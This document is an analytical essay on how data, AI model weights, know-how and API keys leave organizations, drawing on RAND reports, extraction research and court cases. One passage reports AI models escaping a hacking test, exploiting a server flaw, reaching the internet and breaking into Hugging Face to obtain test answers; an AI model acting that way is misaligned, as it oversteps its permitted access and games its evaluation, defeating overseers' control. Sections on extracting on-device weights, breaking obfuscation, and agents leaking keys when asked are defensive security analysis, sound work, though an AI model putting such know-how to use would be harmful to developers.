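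Suppose a hospital group loses 100 laptops full of patient records every year. If it encrypts 90% of its laptops to that standard, the number of losses it reports falls from 100 to about 10, even though employees still lose 100 laptops and carry just as many files out of the building. Patients are better protected, but most of the evidence about whether employees are moving more data onto devices has disappeared.

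Companies knew about the exemption. In Dark Reading's *University taps PGP to protect faculty, staff laptops*, Jon Allen, the information security officer at Baylor University in Texas, explained the decision to encrypt its laptops at a cost of less than $30 per person. State law excused organizations from notifying people if the lost data were encrypted, which Allen called "a pretty big motivator". The health records can't show how much of the decline came from encryption, how much from the reporting exemption, and how much from people keeping fewer files on their laptops.

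Encryption also affects the mix of breaches. It protects data on a stolen laptop, because the thief usually lacks the password, but it does much less against an intruder who logs in from elsewhere with an employee's stolen password. The American Hospital Association found that all the hacked data in the health breaches it reviewed were either stored unencrypted or open to intruders who had stolen the credentials to read them. As encryption spreads, device breaches should therefore become a smaller share of recorded breaches, even if nobody changes how they handle files.

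Deliberate copying could also be recorded under other categories. According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, organizations choose "other" as the location when, for example, an employee has taken data and they aren't sure where the data were at the time. This category included nine of the large breaches in 2024 and 7,438 of the small ones, though it also covers impostors and other uncertain cases. Organizations commonly told the office that they had disciplined employees for breaking rules on removing patient data from the premises or for looking at records improperly. Some employees were clearly still taking data out, but the figures don't show how many used a device.

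The health records are good evidence that lost and stolen devices now cause few of the breaches that organizations have to report. They are much weaker evidence about people copying files on purpose, which is what Westland's claim is about.

### Removable drives on separated networks

Help Net Security's *Secure USB flash drives* reports that Agent.btz, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), infected US Army networks in late 2008, which led to a ban on all removable storage. The ban was a response to malicious software coming in, but a ban that actually stops computers from accepting drives also stops people from copying files onto those drives.

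A ban on portable devices is hardest to maintain where network controls are strictest. Organizations with very sensitive data may separate their networks so that no file can pass between them electronically. People still need to move some files across, and Opdenbusch, Fischer and colleagues note in *Just Make it Invisible to the User?* that high-security organizations use USB drives to do so. This is the most convincing way strict controls could push data onto portable devices. Carrying a drive from one network to the other is part of the job, so nobody is circumventing the controls.

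Opdenbusch and colleagues watched 14 people use a company's drive encryption, which was almost completely invisible to users, and then interviewed them. The knowledge of the encryption that participants showed in the interviews differed sharply from how they had dealt with it during the task. The study is small, but it suggests that people who carry data between networks may not know how well the data are protected.

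An employee who takes files out on a drive without approval needs permission to open the files, a computer that will write to the drive, and an employer that doesn't watch what people copy. The company in Kirlappos's thesis met all these conditions. Its employees worked with the files every day, plugged in their own drives, and saw little sign of enforcement. One admitted not knowing "how heavily that is monitored". A leak through a lost company laptop requires much less, because the employer has already put the files, or access to them, on the laptop.

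Someone who wants to leak files is therefore most likely to switch to a portable drive at a company that controls its network strictly but its ports loosely. If the company controls both loosely, uploading the files is easier than finding a drive. If it controls both strictly, the leaker has to try something else, such as photographing a screen. Any of these companies could have an effective opinion under SOX, so the opinion can't be used to tell them apart.

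## How model weights can leave

Model weights are harder to carry out on a portable drive than customer records, because few employees need the files and most copies sit on servers in data centers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) adds that the weights of frontier models (the most capable ones of their time) run to terabytes, which should make unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. Their size is an obstacle over a slow network connection, but much less of one when someone copies them to a drive.

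### How long a copy takes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second transfers it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer takes about 93 days. The table compares these times with those for other models and for a fast portable drive, which writes 1 gigabyte per second.

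| Parameters | Size | Network at 1 gigabit/s | Network at 1 megabit/s | Portable drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, 1 byte each | 3 gigabytes | 24 seconds | 6.7 hours | 3 seconds |
| 65 billion, 2 bytes each | 130 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days | 2 minutes |
| 1 trillion, 1 byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 17 minutes |
| 1 trillion, 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 33 minutes |

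An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. It is meant to hold a thief to the rate in the table's 1-megabit column, at which copying the weights out takes three months. Over that time the thief is more likely to be noticed, and the model loses value as better ones come out. But the cap doesn't stop someone from carrying them out on a portable drive, because that data never passes through the network exit.

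The drive therefore matters only where someone can connect it to a machine that holds readable weights or can fetch them. That excludes a server in a locked room that blocks external drives, but includes a researcher's laptop that can download the weights over the developer's internal network. A cap on data leaving that network doesn't slow the download to the laptop.

Size also protects weights less than the table suggests. Developers routinely compress weights by storing each number in fewer bits, which lowers quality somewhat, and a thief may be content with the compressed version. A thief who already has an encrypted copy needs only the key. According to RAND, many experts think side channels (the electrical, radio or acoustic signals that equipment gives off) carry too little data to leak a full set of weights, but a key is small enough to leak this way.

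### Who can reach a usable copy

A thief can use a stolen copy of a model's weights if it is unencrypted or if they can decrypt it. The number of people who could obtain a copy changes over the model's life.

During training, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of chips, and the software regularly saves the whole set so that a crash doesn't ruin the run. Each save, called a checkpoint, is a full copy of the partly trained model. The engineers who run the job and the cluster's administrators can usually read the checkpoints. If the developer rents the machines, the cloud company's staff also control the hardware.

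The finished weights then go into storage, normally encrypted, and access depends on whose accounts can request the key. Other copies may be less secure than the main one, and RAND treats them as a separate route to the weights. They include backups, checkpoints left over from training, and copies that a researcher made for temporary use and forgot. RAND's precedents come from outside AI. In two of them, the loss did harm because somebody had put a copy on a portable device. A thief stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had records of 17.5 million veterans and serving troops. In 2017, an employee of Heathrow Airport in London dropped an unencrypted USB drive in the street. It held details of security patrols and camera locations.

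The few researchers who need the files are the most likely to have such copies. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND would avoid the dispute by giving researchers a software interface that lets them run experiments but not copy the file, since most uses of the weights don't require free access to all of them.

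Once the model is in service, every machine that answers customers must hold the weights in readable form while it runs, and must be reachable from outside. This stage probably has the most copies of the weights, but customers receive only answers. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it offers its best models to outsiders through an API (a connection for software) partly so that the weights "remain controlled".

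A model's answers carry some information about its weights. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary API access to recover the embedding matrix, a small part of a model that converts tokens into numbers, from several OpenAI models. A thief can gain much more through distillation, which copies some of a model's ability without its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies warned about distillation in September 2026.

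Model weights are hard to steal from serving machines with a portable drive. The technicians who can touch the hardware usually have no account that can read the weights, and the engineers who have such accounts usually work elsewhere, so a thief would need both kinds of access or an accomplice. One person could steal the weights alone from a research workstation that has a local copy.

When a developer gives a copy of its model weights to a cloud company, an outside evaluator or an early customer, that organization's employees can access the weights too, so the weights' security also depends on that organization.

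### The leaks on record

RAND knew of one leading model, or arguably two, that had leaked by 2024 and could not be recovered. It cites Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024.

Both copies seem to have leaked from outside recipients, not from the developer's own machines. Meta was sending LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and a copy appeared on a public file-sharing network about a week after the release. One of the recipients is the most likely source, although Meta never publicly confirmed who leaked it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model.

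Stricter controls at Meta's or Mistral's own boundary would probably not have prevented either leak. Large file size didn't prevent the spread. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, and strangers were soon downloading it over home connections. Still, the leaks are weak precedents for the theft of a closely guarded model, because both companies had already chosen to share the files.

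No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. That is only mildly reassuring, because a developer might not notice such a theft and might not have to report it. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

In an October 2026 case, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a portable recorder in a conference room, and the company dismissed the engineer, according to SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The charge is unproven. Such a recorder threatens the know-how that staff discuss far more than it threatens terabytes of model weights.

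### RAND's 38 routes and five security levels

With so few cases to count, RAND relied on experts. It interviewed 32, of whom 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and only two specialized in insider threats. The result is a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- unauthorized physical access (7)
- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation (5)
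- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion (5)
- running unauthorized code (4)
- compromising existing credentials (4)
- undermining the access control system (4)
- bypassing the main security system, for example through a stray copy (3)
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps (3)
- supply chain attacks (3)

The list shows which vectors are possible, not how common they are. A vector could be included if someone had used it successfully against a real system of any kind, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for secret uses.

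Physical access and human intelligence account for 12 of the 38 vectors, but that share doesn't measure the risk from insiders. The physical category includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, and RAND notes that insider threats span many of the other categories. For example, an employee might misuse a credential or know where a forgotten backup is. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

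Only one of the 38 vectors has portable devices in its name, and it concerns devices that come into the firm. An attacker leaves an infected drive for an employee to find and plug in. Drives that carry data out appear under attacks on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. RAND says data usually leaves such networks on USB drives. It cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 families of malicious software that used USB devices to attack such networks over 15 years and suspected states of being behind all 17. This is some support for the idea that drives matter most where the network is closed, but the suspected attackers were foreign governments, and an employee who plugged in an infected drive may not have known what it was doing.

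RAND then sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The table lists some of the measures that affect copies and devices.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures on copies and devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Best-effort encryption and an access log |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, with monitoring of all copies |
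| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, and sweeps for unauthorized devices |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | No devices near the stored weights, and hardware limits on output |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, and supervision of everyone with access |

RAND's level 2 already addresses lost laptops, because the weights shouldn't be on them, but it doesn't address dishonest employees. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for that level, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks there. A developer could therefore meet every level 2 requirement and still be exposed to the behavior that Westland thought the Sarbanes-Oxley data revealed. No developer could reach level 5 in 2024.

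RAND also warns that strength in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. Blocking every USB port would help little if a forgotten backup were in a badly protected cloud account.

In 2026, RAND extended the framework to know-how, with 44 attack vectors. A bigger change is that AI models can now find their own way through a developer's network, whereas the 2024 report classified attackers by the resources of the people and organizations behind them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that several of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. The models had no direct internet access but could install software packages through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server, moved through OpenAI's research environment to a machine with an internet connection, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, to get the answers to the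 test.

The models were looking for test answers, not weights, but a path out of a research environment is dangerous whatever is taken out through it. Opening this one required neither a dishonest employee nor a portable drive. OpenAI afterward deactivated one of the models, an internal research prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it, which reduced the number of people who can reach a readable copy of its weights.

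### Weights on phones

Some developers deliberately put weights on devices they don't control. A model that runs on a phone responds quickly, works without a connection and keeps the user's data on the device, but the phone's owner holds a copy of the weights and has unlimited time to try to extract them. These models are also small. Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters and a separate model that runs on Apple's servers. At one byte per parameter, the on-device model would occupy 3 gigabytes, so its size would not make it hard to copy.

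Encryption protects a model on a phone less than it protects data on a stolen laptop, because the phone has to decrypt the model to run it. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses on phones, describes several tools that copy the decrypted weights from memory after an app loads its model.

Researchers have measured how often extraction works:

- An older study cited in *NeuroDeX* (2025) found that 41% of apps with machine learning did nothing to protect their models, and that 66% of the protected ones were extractable anyway. If both percentages count apps, about 80% of the apps were open to extraction.
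- *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, cites an analysis of more than 200,000 Android apps that extracted 16,500 models. This isn't a success rate, because most apps don't contain a model.
- The same review reports that DeMistify, an automated tool, managed to reuse the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83%.

The newest figures, from *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), concern Apple's operating systems. The researchers collected 1,137 model files and bundles from system images and two devices and found that 368 of them (32%) exposed weights without encryption. That count is slightly high, because 43 of the 281 separate weight files that looked unencrypted had identical sampled values throughout, which is weak evidence that they were readable weights. The 281 files total less than 400 megabytes and belong to small models for jobs such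 as filtering text messages and predicting battery use. Apple may not have thought them worth hiding, so the 32% is poor evidence of how it protects its language model. The researchers also found that all 22 iPad model files in one format were identical to the iPhone versions. When devices share a file like this, an attacker needs to extract it from only one of them.

Other findings are less bleak for developers. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* notes that the more advanced techniques, which read memory or side channels, often work in the laboratory but fail on real apps. Huang and colleagues call model theft "far from trivial", because some developers write their own encryption and AI software, which generic tools can't handle. The high success rates probably come from the many apps with weak protection or none, and a developer with a valuable model could protect it better than the average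 app does.

Language models would be better protected if they ran in a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip that even the phone's operating system can't read. *TZ-LLM* (2025) presents such a design, on the grounds that owners can jailbreak their phones, which removes the manufacturer's restrictions. But the protected area usually has too little memory and computing power for a whole language model, so many designs send the heavy arithmetic, in disguised form, to the ordinary graphics processor.

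*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes these disguises. The model has to calculate XW, where X is its input and W is a secret table of weights. The protected area scrambles W into another table, W̃, and sends that to the graphics processor, which returns XW̃. The protected area then unscrambles this to get XW. Adding completely random noise R to W would hide it well, but removing the noise afterward requires calculating XR, which takes as much work as calculating XW. Designers have therefore used scrambling that takes less work to undo, such as shuffling or rescaling the columns of W, or adding noise with a simple structure.

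The methods that need little computation leave too much of W recognizable. If a developer made the secret model by training a public one further, its columns still resemble the public ones, which lets an attacker undo most of the scrambling. A little extra training, typically with less than 1% of the original task data, then gives the attacker an imitation with similar accuracy, though not an exact copy. The attack worked against several published schemes, including three from 2025, in tests on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger scheme that reduced the imitation's accuracy, on average, to about what an attacker could get without seeing any weights, but they tested it only against their existing attack. A developer whose model has no public ancestor would also be safer, since the attack needs one for comparison.

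### Weights on customers' premises

Some customers want to run a model on their own servers, which RAND lists among the five environments where weights need protection. The customer's administrators control the machines, the room and usually the ports. The model may be far larger than any that runs on a phone, and someone who can plug in a drive may also be able to read the weights. A portable drive is more useful to a thief here than at any earlier stage, and the developer has no guards on site and may not have access to the logs.

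No comparable measurements seem to be public for how well developers protect weights on customers' servers. The results from phones don't transfer, because large servers can use confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it even from the machine's administrator. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this would be a major improvement, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors support it, and Zhou and colleagues excluded such processors from their study.

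If confidential computing works as intended, a drive that someone plugs into the customer's server will pick up only encrypted data. An attacker would then have to target the hardware. RAND judges that skilled state actors can break into specially hardened chips, and a customer who helped them could give them as much time alone with the machine as they needed. Developers can also watermark a model by hiding a mark in it that survives copying. Huang and colleagues describe this as a way to prove ownership after the other protections have failed. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the developer might be able to identify whose copy leaked, but watermarking can't recover the weights.

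## How datasets, code and know-how leave

A developer can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories. In RAND's July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore judge know-how harder to protect than weights.

### RAND's case that know-how is harder to protect

The report lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as RAND's 2024 list for weights:

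- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps (9)
- unauthorized physical access (9)
- human intelligence (7)
- attacks specific to AI (5)
- supply chain attacks (4)
- running unauthorized code (3)
- compromising existing credentials (3)
- undermining the access control system (2)
- bypassing that system altogether (2)

The six new vectors are former employees, elicitation (drawing information out of someone in conversation), surveillance from outside the workplace, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and poisoned training data that makes a model collect or leak insights. None of these requires a portable drive. The list also includes the removal of devices and storage, a risk that RAND links to research in homes, coworking spaces and conference venues.

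RAND describes the other 38 vectors as inherited from the 2024 list, but it must have merged, split or moved some of them, because the category for unusual access grew from three vectors to nine and only two of the newly added vectors are in it. Physical access, human intelligence and unusual access together made up 15 of the 38 vectors for weights and make up 25 of the 44 for know-how. As with the 2024 list, the counts don't show how often thieves use each route.

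Know-how also takes up little space. In its notes on coding its interviews, RAND gives a 30-minute call as an example of how someone could pass on an insight. Such a call contains about 4,500 words, or 27 kilobytes when typed out. The table shows how long a thief would take to send this and other material under an egress limit of 1 megabit per second, assuming 40 bytes per line of code.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabit/s |
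|---|---|---|
| A 30-minute explanation, typed out | 27 kilobytes | 0.2 seconds |
| 50,000 lines of code | 2 megabytes | 16 seconds |
| 100,000 worked examples for training | 200 megabytes | 27 minutes |
| A model with a trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 terabyte | 93 days |
| 10 trillion tokens of training text | 40 terabytes | 10 years |

A data transfer limit that delays the removal of a model's weights by three months delays an explanation of technical know-how by only a fifth of a second. Banning portable drives wouldn't help either, because an employee can give the explanation over a call. The largest datasets are even harder to move than weights, but a small set of examples written by experts can be sent out in under half an hour under the same limit.

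Some know-how leaks without being stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders can infer certain methods, such as the concept of reasoning models, from how a product behaves. Controls at the developer boundary cannot hide methods that customers can observe by using the product.

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing secret work so that few people know all of it. If a developer splits ten secret methods evenly among five groups and lets nobody belong to more than one, a departing researcher can take two methods to a competitor instead of all ten. But AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and the division prevents that.

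The five security levels for know-how address the same classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Level 1 adds little to the protections for weights. Level 2 adds encrypted disks on machines that hold sensitive work, need-to-know sharing, and exit procedures for departing employees. Level 3 adds bans on removable drives and on using personal devices for AI research, controls on copying and screen captures, and software that looks for unusual employee behavior. As with weights, level 3 is the first level meant to stop insiders.

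Many of the measures added above level 3 restrict people. Level 4 includes screening employees as they leave secure workspaces, strict rules on foreign travel, and a duty to report relationships. Level 5 forbids remote work on the protected insights and includes living quarters on site. RAND's experts mostly agreed that such measures would be very costly, but disagreed about whether any secret justified them.

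### Testing the judgment

RAND had less evidence for its judgment than the long list suggests. Only one of the 20 experts specialized in AI research, while three specialized in human intelligence attacks, the category that workshop participants consistently put first. RAND asked the experts to rate each attack as feasible or not, and converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score means many experts thought an attack could work, even if it rarely happens.

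The framework also partly determines how know-how compares with weights. Each level for know-how includes the measures from the same level for weights and adds others, so the know-how level can't be less demanding than the weights level.

Stolen know-how is of little use to anyone who can't already train models. The know-how that leaks most easily in conversation is therefore probably most useful to other AI developers, who can often get it lawfully by hiring people who have it or by working it out themselves.

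According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A developer needs to keep the short-lived kind secret for only a few weeks, which even an imperfect control might manage. RAND counts this "shelf life" as part of an insight's value, not its security, but it affects how much security a developer needs.

RAND is still right that know-how is harder to keep inside a firm than weights. Its loss is also harder to notice, because conversations don't show up in server logs. The case that losing know-how does more damage than losing weights is weaker, because the damage depends heavily on the recipient.

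### Training data in suitcases

The closest AI parallel to the portable-device claim is a trip a company planned to carry its own data abroad. Huang and Lin (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The 60 drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model, or about 1.3 terabytes per drive.

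The engineers' employer, unnamed in the story, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. US export controls make these chips hard for Chinese companies to buy. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers and later went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. The results were less than a hundredth the size of the data the engineers had brought.

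The engineers used drives because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. Sending 80 terabytes takes a little over a week at 1 gigabit per second and two months at about 120 megabits per second, so the company seems to have expected a connection slower than 120 megabits per second. Employees in Kirlappos's study kept files on their laptops for the same reason, to avoid a slow network.

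The trip is also some evidence of displacement, though at a national border rather than a company's own boundary. People in the industry told Huang and Lin that smuggling chips into China had become harder, which was pushing companies to take their data to chips abroad. The engineers also changed how they carried the drives, which they had packed together on an earlier trip but split among four suitcases in March to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs.

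This case doesn't support Westland's claim about employees. The employer owned the data, had its engineers spend more than eight weeks preparing it, and sent them abroad with it. Nobody got around a control inside the firm, so there would be no reason to record the trip in a breach database.

The story is based on the Journal's own reporting, partly from people involved in such trips. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025), an article from the news agency AFP, repeats the Journal's account without independently confirming it. Malaysia's trade ministry told reporters it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law. It added that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia.

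Size alone protects a dataset from theft no better than it protects model weights. The 40 terabytes of training text in the table would fit on about 30 drives like these, which a thief could carry in two suitcases. Copying the data is a bigger obstacle, because it would take about 11 hours even at a gigabyte per second.

### A storage account left open

A dataset can also leave because someone shares too much of a storage account. In September 2023, the security company Wiz disclosed that Microsoft's AI researchers had posted a link on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that anyone could download some open-source image-recognition models. The link opened the entire storage account, which held 38 terabytes of private data.

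The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages. The account had been open since 2020. Microsoft disabled the link within two days of hearing from Wiz and said no customer data had been exposed. Anyone who followed the link could have taken the files without an insider's help or a portable device, though the open account doesn't prove that anyone did.

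The backups illustrate RAND's argument about know-how better than any of its hypothetical cases. Strangers could access two people's chats and working files, which would ordinarily have stayed on their computers, because someone had stored copies beside material meant for the public. Encrypting the computers or blocking their USB ports wouldn't have helped. RAND's experts thought even amateurs could exploit this kind of misconfiguration.

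Datasets can also leave through the contractors who write and grade training examples. RAND lists "vendors with access to information" among supply chain attacks. A contractor's employee may have the same files as the developer's staff but work on machines that the developer doesn't manage. In that case, the files have crossed the developer boundary before anyone misuses them.

### Linwei Ding and Google

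The best-documented case of an insider taking AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. Prosecutors later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026.

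According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the material to a personal computer.

The files had been outside Google's control for months by the time they reached the computer. If a record noted only where they ended up, someone could classify this as a portable-device case, although a ban on portable devices at Google would have stopped none of the uploads.

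In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). He upheld the seven convictions for trade secret theft. On September 1, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned the associated business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

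The stolen secrets described Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. RAND's definition of algorithmic insights would cover some of this software, because the definition includes ways of running models more efficiently, but it leaves out computing hardware. Model weights and training data do not appear in the Justice Department's account.

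It is unclear how useful the files were. The prosecution said that Ding had told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The defense argued that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In the August ruling, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The case suggests that someone can take many technical documents and still be far from able to build a supercomputer.

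### OpenAI, Apple and the people who moved between them

The claims in two related disputes about departing employees are still allegations. In a court filing of October 14, 2026, OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 secret files about an unreleased product to personal accounts (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*). The employee had come from Apple and went back after six months. OpenAI says that the employee sent some of the files just after midnight on their last day, and presented OpenAI's product plans to Apple's senior leaders.

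Apple denies this. It says it found no OpenAI files on its servers and that the phone numbers OpenAI supplied didn't match the employee's work number. OpenAI has not yet brought a counterclaim, but it asked the court for a schedule that would let it investigate and sue later if necessary.

The filing came in a case Apple started in July, accusing former employees of taking hardware secrets to OpenAI. One of them is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple has since said that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its information, and has called this "misappropriation at the organizational level" (Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). OpenAI disputes Apple's account, and the trial will probably not begin until October 2027.

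Both sides' allegations concern consumer hardware. The files OpenAI says it lost include pictures of a device and manufacturing data, which have little to do with how it trains models. The cases are still informative because an AI researcher who wanted to take a training recipe would have had much the same opportunities as a hardware engineer. But the cases can't show whether AI developers guard training recipes more carefully than product designs.

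The dispute also shows what a company can do after know-how has left. Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple a preliminary injunction, and OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues. The court can enforce that agreement, but the information remains usable, unlike a revoked API credential. This remedy also works only if the company knows who has the information and can take them to a US court.

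### The routes compared

The table also lists the recorder that an OpenAI engineer allegedly hid in a conference room. This portable-device case is unusual because the device would have collected speech rather than files.

| Case | What left | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' trip to Malaysia | The company's own training data | Physical device | Reported; authorized by the owner |
| Microsoft's storage account | Backups, passwords and chats | Exposed storage account | Exposure confirmed; no theft shown |
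| Linwei Ding | Google's chip and supercomputer secrets | Personal online account, later a personal computer | Convicted of theft; appealing |
| OpenAI's former employee | Files on an unreleased device | Personal accounts | Alleged; denied by Apple |
| Apple's former employees | Hardware secrets | Not established | Alleged; disputed by OpenAI |
| Recorder at OpenAI | Possibly conversations | Physical device | Charged; unproven |

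The only proven theft in the table went through a personal online account. Nobody in the table has been shown to have stolen a dataset, source code or know-how on a portable drive. No case is known to have gone through a contractor, and none involves only what someone remembered. These cases don't show that developers should worry mainly about online accounts.

### Why the cases that came to light can't give the true shares

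Thefts of know-how, like data breaches, are missing from the public record when nobody notices or reports them, and the chance of that differs greatly by route. An upload to a personal account may leave records with both the employer and the account provider. Copying files to a drive may leave a record on the employee's computer, if the employer keeps such logs. Someone who remembers a method and describes it to a new employer may leave no record.

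The table below shows the effect with invented numbers. It assumes 200 thefts, half of them by memory.

| Route | Thefts | Chance of a court case | Court cases | Share of thefts | Share of court cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal online account | 50 | 20% | 10 | 25% | 77% |
| Portable drive | 50 | 4% | 2 | 25% | 15% |
| Memory | 100 | 1% | 1 | 50% | 8% |

Online accounts are used in a quarter of the thefts in this example but appear in more than three quarters of the court cases. Dividing the number of court cases for each route by the chance that a theft by that route leads to one would give the number of thefts, but nobody knows those chances for AI developers, and they vary between companies. At a company that logs every drive and ignores web traffic, the court cases would make drives look like the main problem.

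Google cut off Ding's network access after learning of a presentation to investors and a separate company, according to Poritz (2026), in *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. This was more than a year after the first uploads. An employee who took the same documents but didn't look for investors would have given Google less reason to investigate.

Even after a theft is discovered, estimates of its size can change as investigators learn more. The first indictment accused Ding of uploading more than 500 files and the second alleged more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

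Former employees are also probably overrepresented in lawsuits. Lawyers say AI companies are turning to trade secret suits because competition for engineers is fierce and AI technology has little other legal protection (Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*). A company has an obvious reason to sue when an engineer leaves for a competitor. It has less reason when an employee has copied files and stayed, or when a lawsuit would draw attention to its own poor security. Still, RAND's experts did think that even amateurs could exploit former employees as a source.

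The law also biases the evidence on the claim about strict controls. Under US law, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Companies with almost no controls may be unable to win a trade secret case and may not try. Most proven thefts will therefore come from companies with controls, whatever effect the controls have on how people steal. Someone who counted those cases could easily repeat Westland's mistake and conclude that controls had caused the thefts or changed their route.

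Searches that aren't triggered by a monitoring alert would give better evidence. The agreement between Apple and OpenAI provides for forensic copies of the devices of 14 employees who may have Apple's data, so investigators may find files that neither company's monitoring detected. But these 14 are not a random sample of employees, and copying their devices won't show what they remember.

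## How API credentials leak and what they let out

A developer can revoke a leaked API credential but not stolen know-how or model weights. But many leaked credentials keep working for months or years because their owners never learn of the leak or delete only the copy that somebody noticed.

### Why people copy keys

The usual credential is a static API key, which a program sends with every request and the service accepts from anyone who has it. These keys work until someone revokes them, as Gao, Wang and colleagues explain in *Mind your key* (2026).

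A program needs its API key wherever it runs, so the key spreads with the code. An engineer might save the key in a settings file on a laptop, paste it into a notebook for an experiment, and send it in a chat message to a colleague, who saves it too. The key now exists in four places, and the engineer may remember only one of them.

*LM-Scout* (2025), a study of Android apps, found developer kits that require API keys to be in the app's code and offer no safer option. GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked credentials, reports in *the state of secrets sprawl 2026* (2026) that popular setup guides for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) often recommend putting keys directly into configuration files. MCP is a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. About 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded began entirely outside code, in places like the chat service Slack, where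 people share keys when something has broken and a colleague needs access fast.

People also paste keys into chatbots. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found 34 different real keys in users' messages in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and some were still in use.

Copies of credentials can also end up in AI agents. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found credential problems in 520 of 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The most common cause was debugging code that prints the key. Agent software feeds printed text back to the model, so anyone who can chat with the agent may be able to get the key by asking for it.

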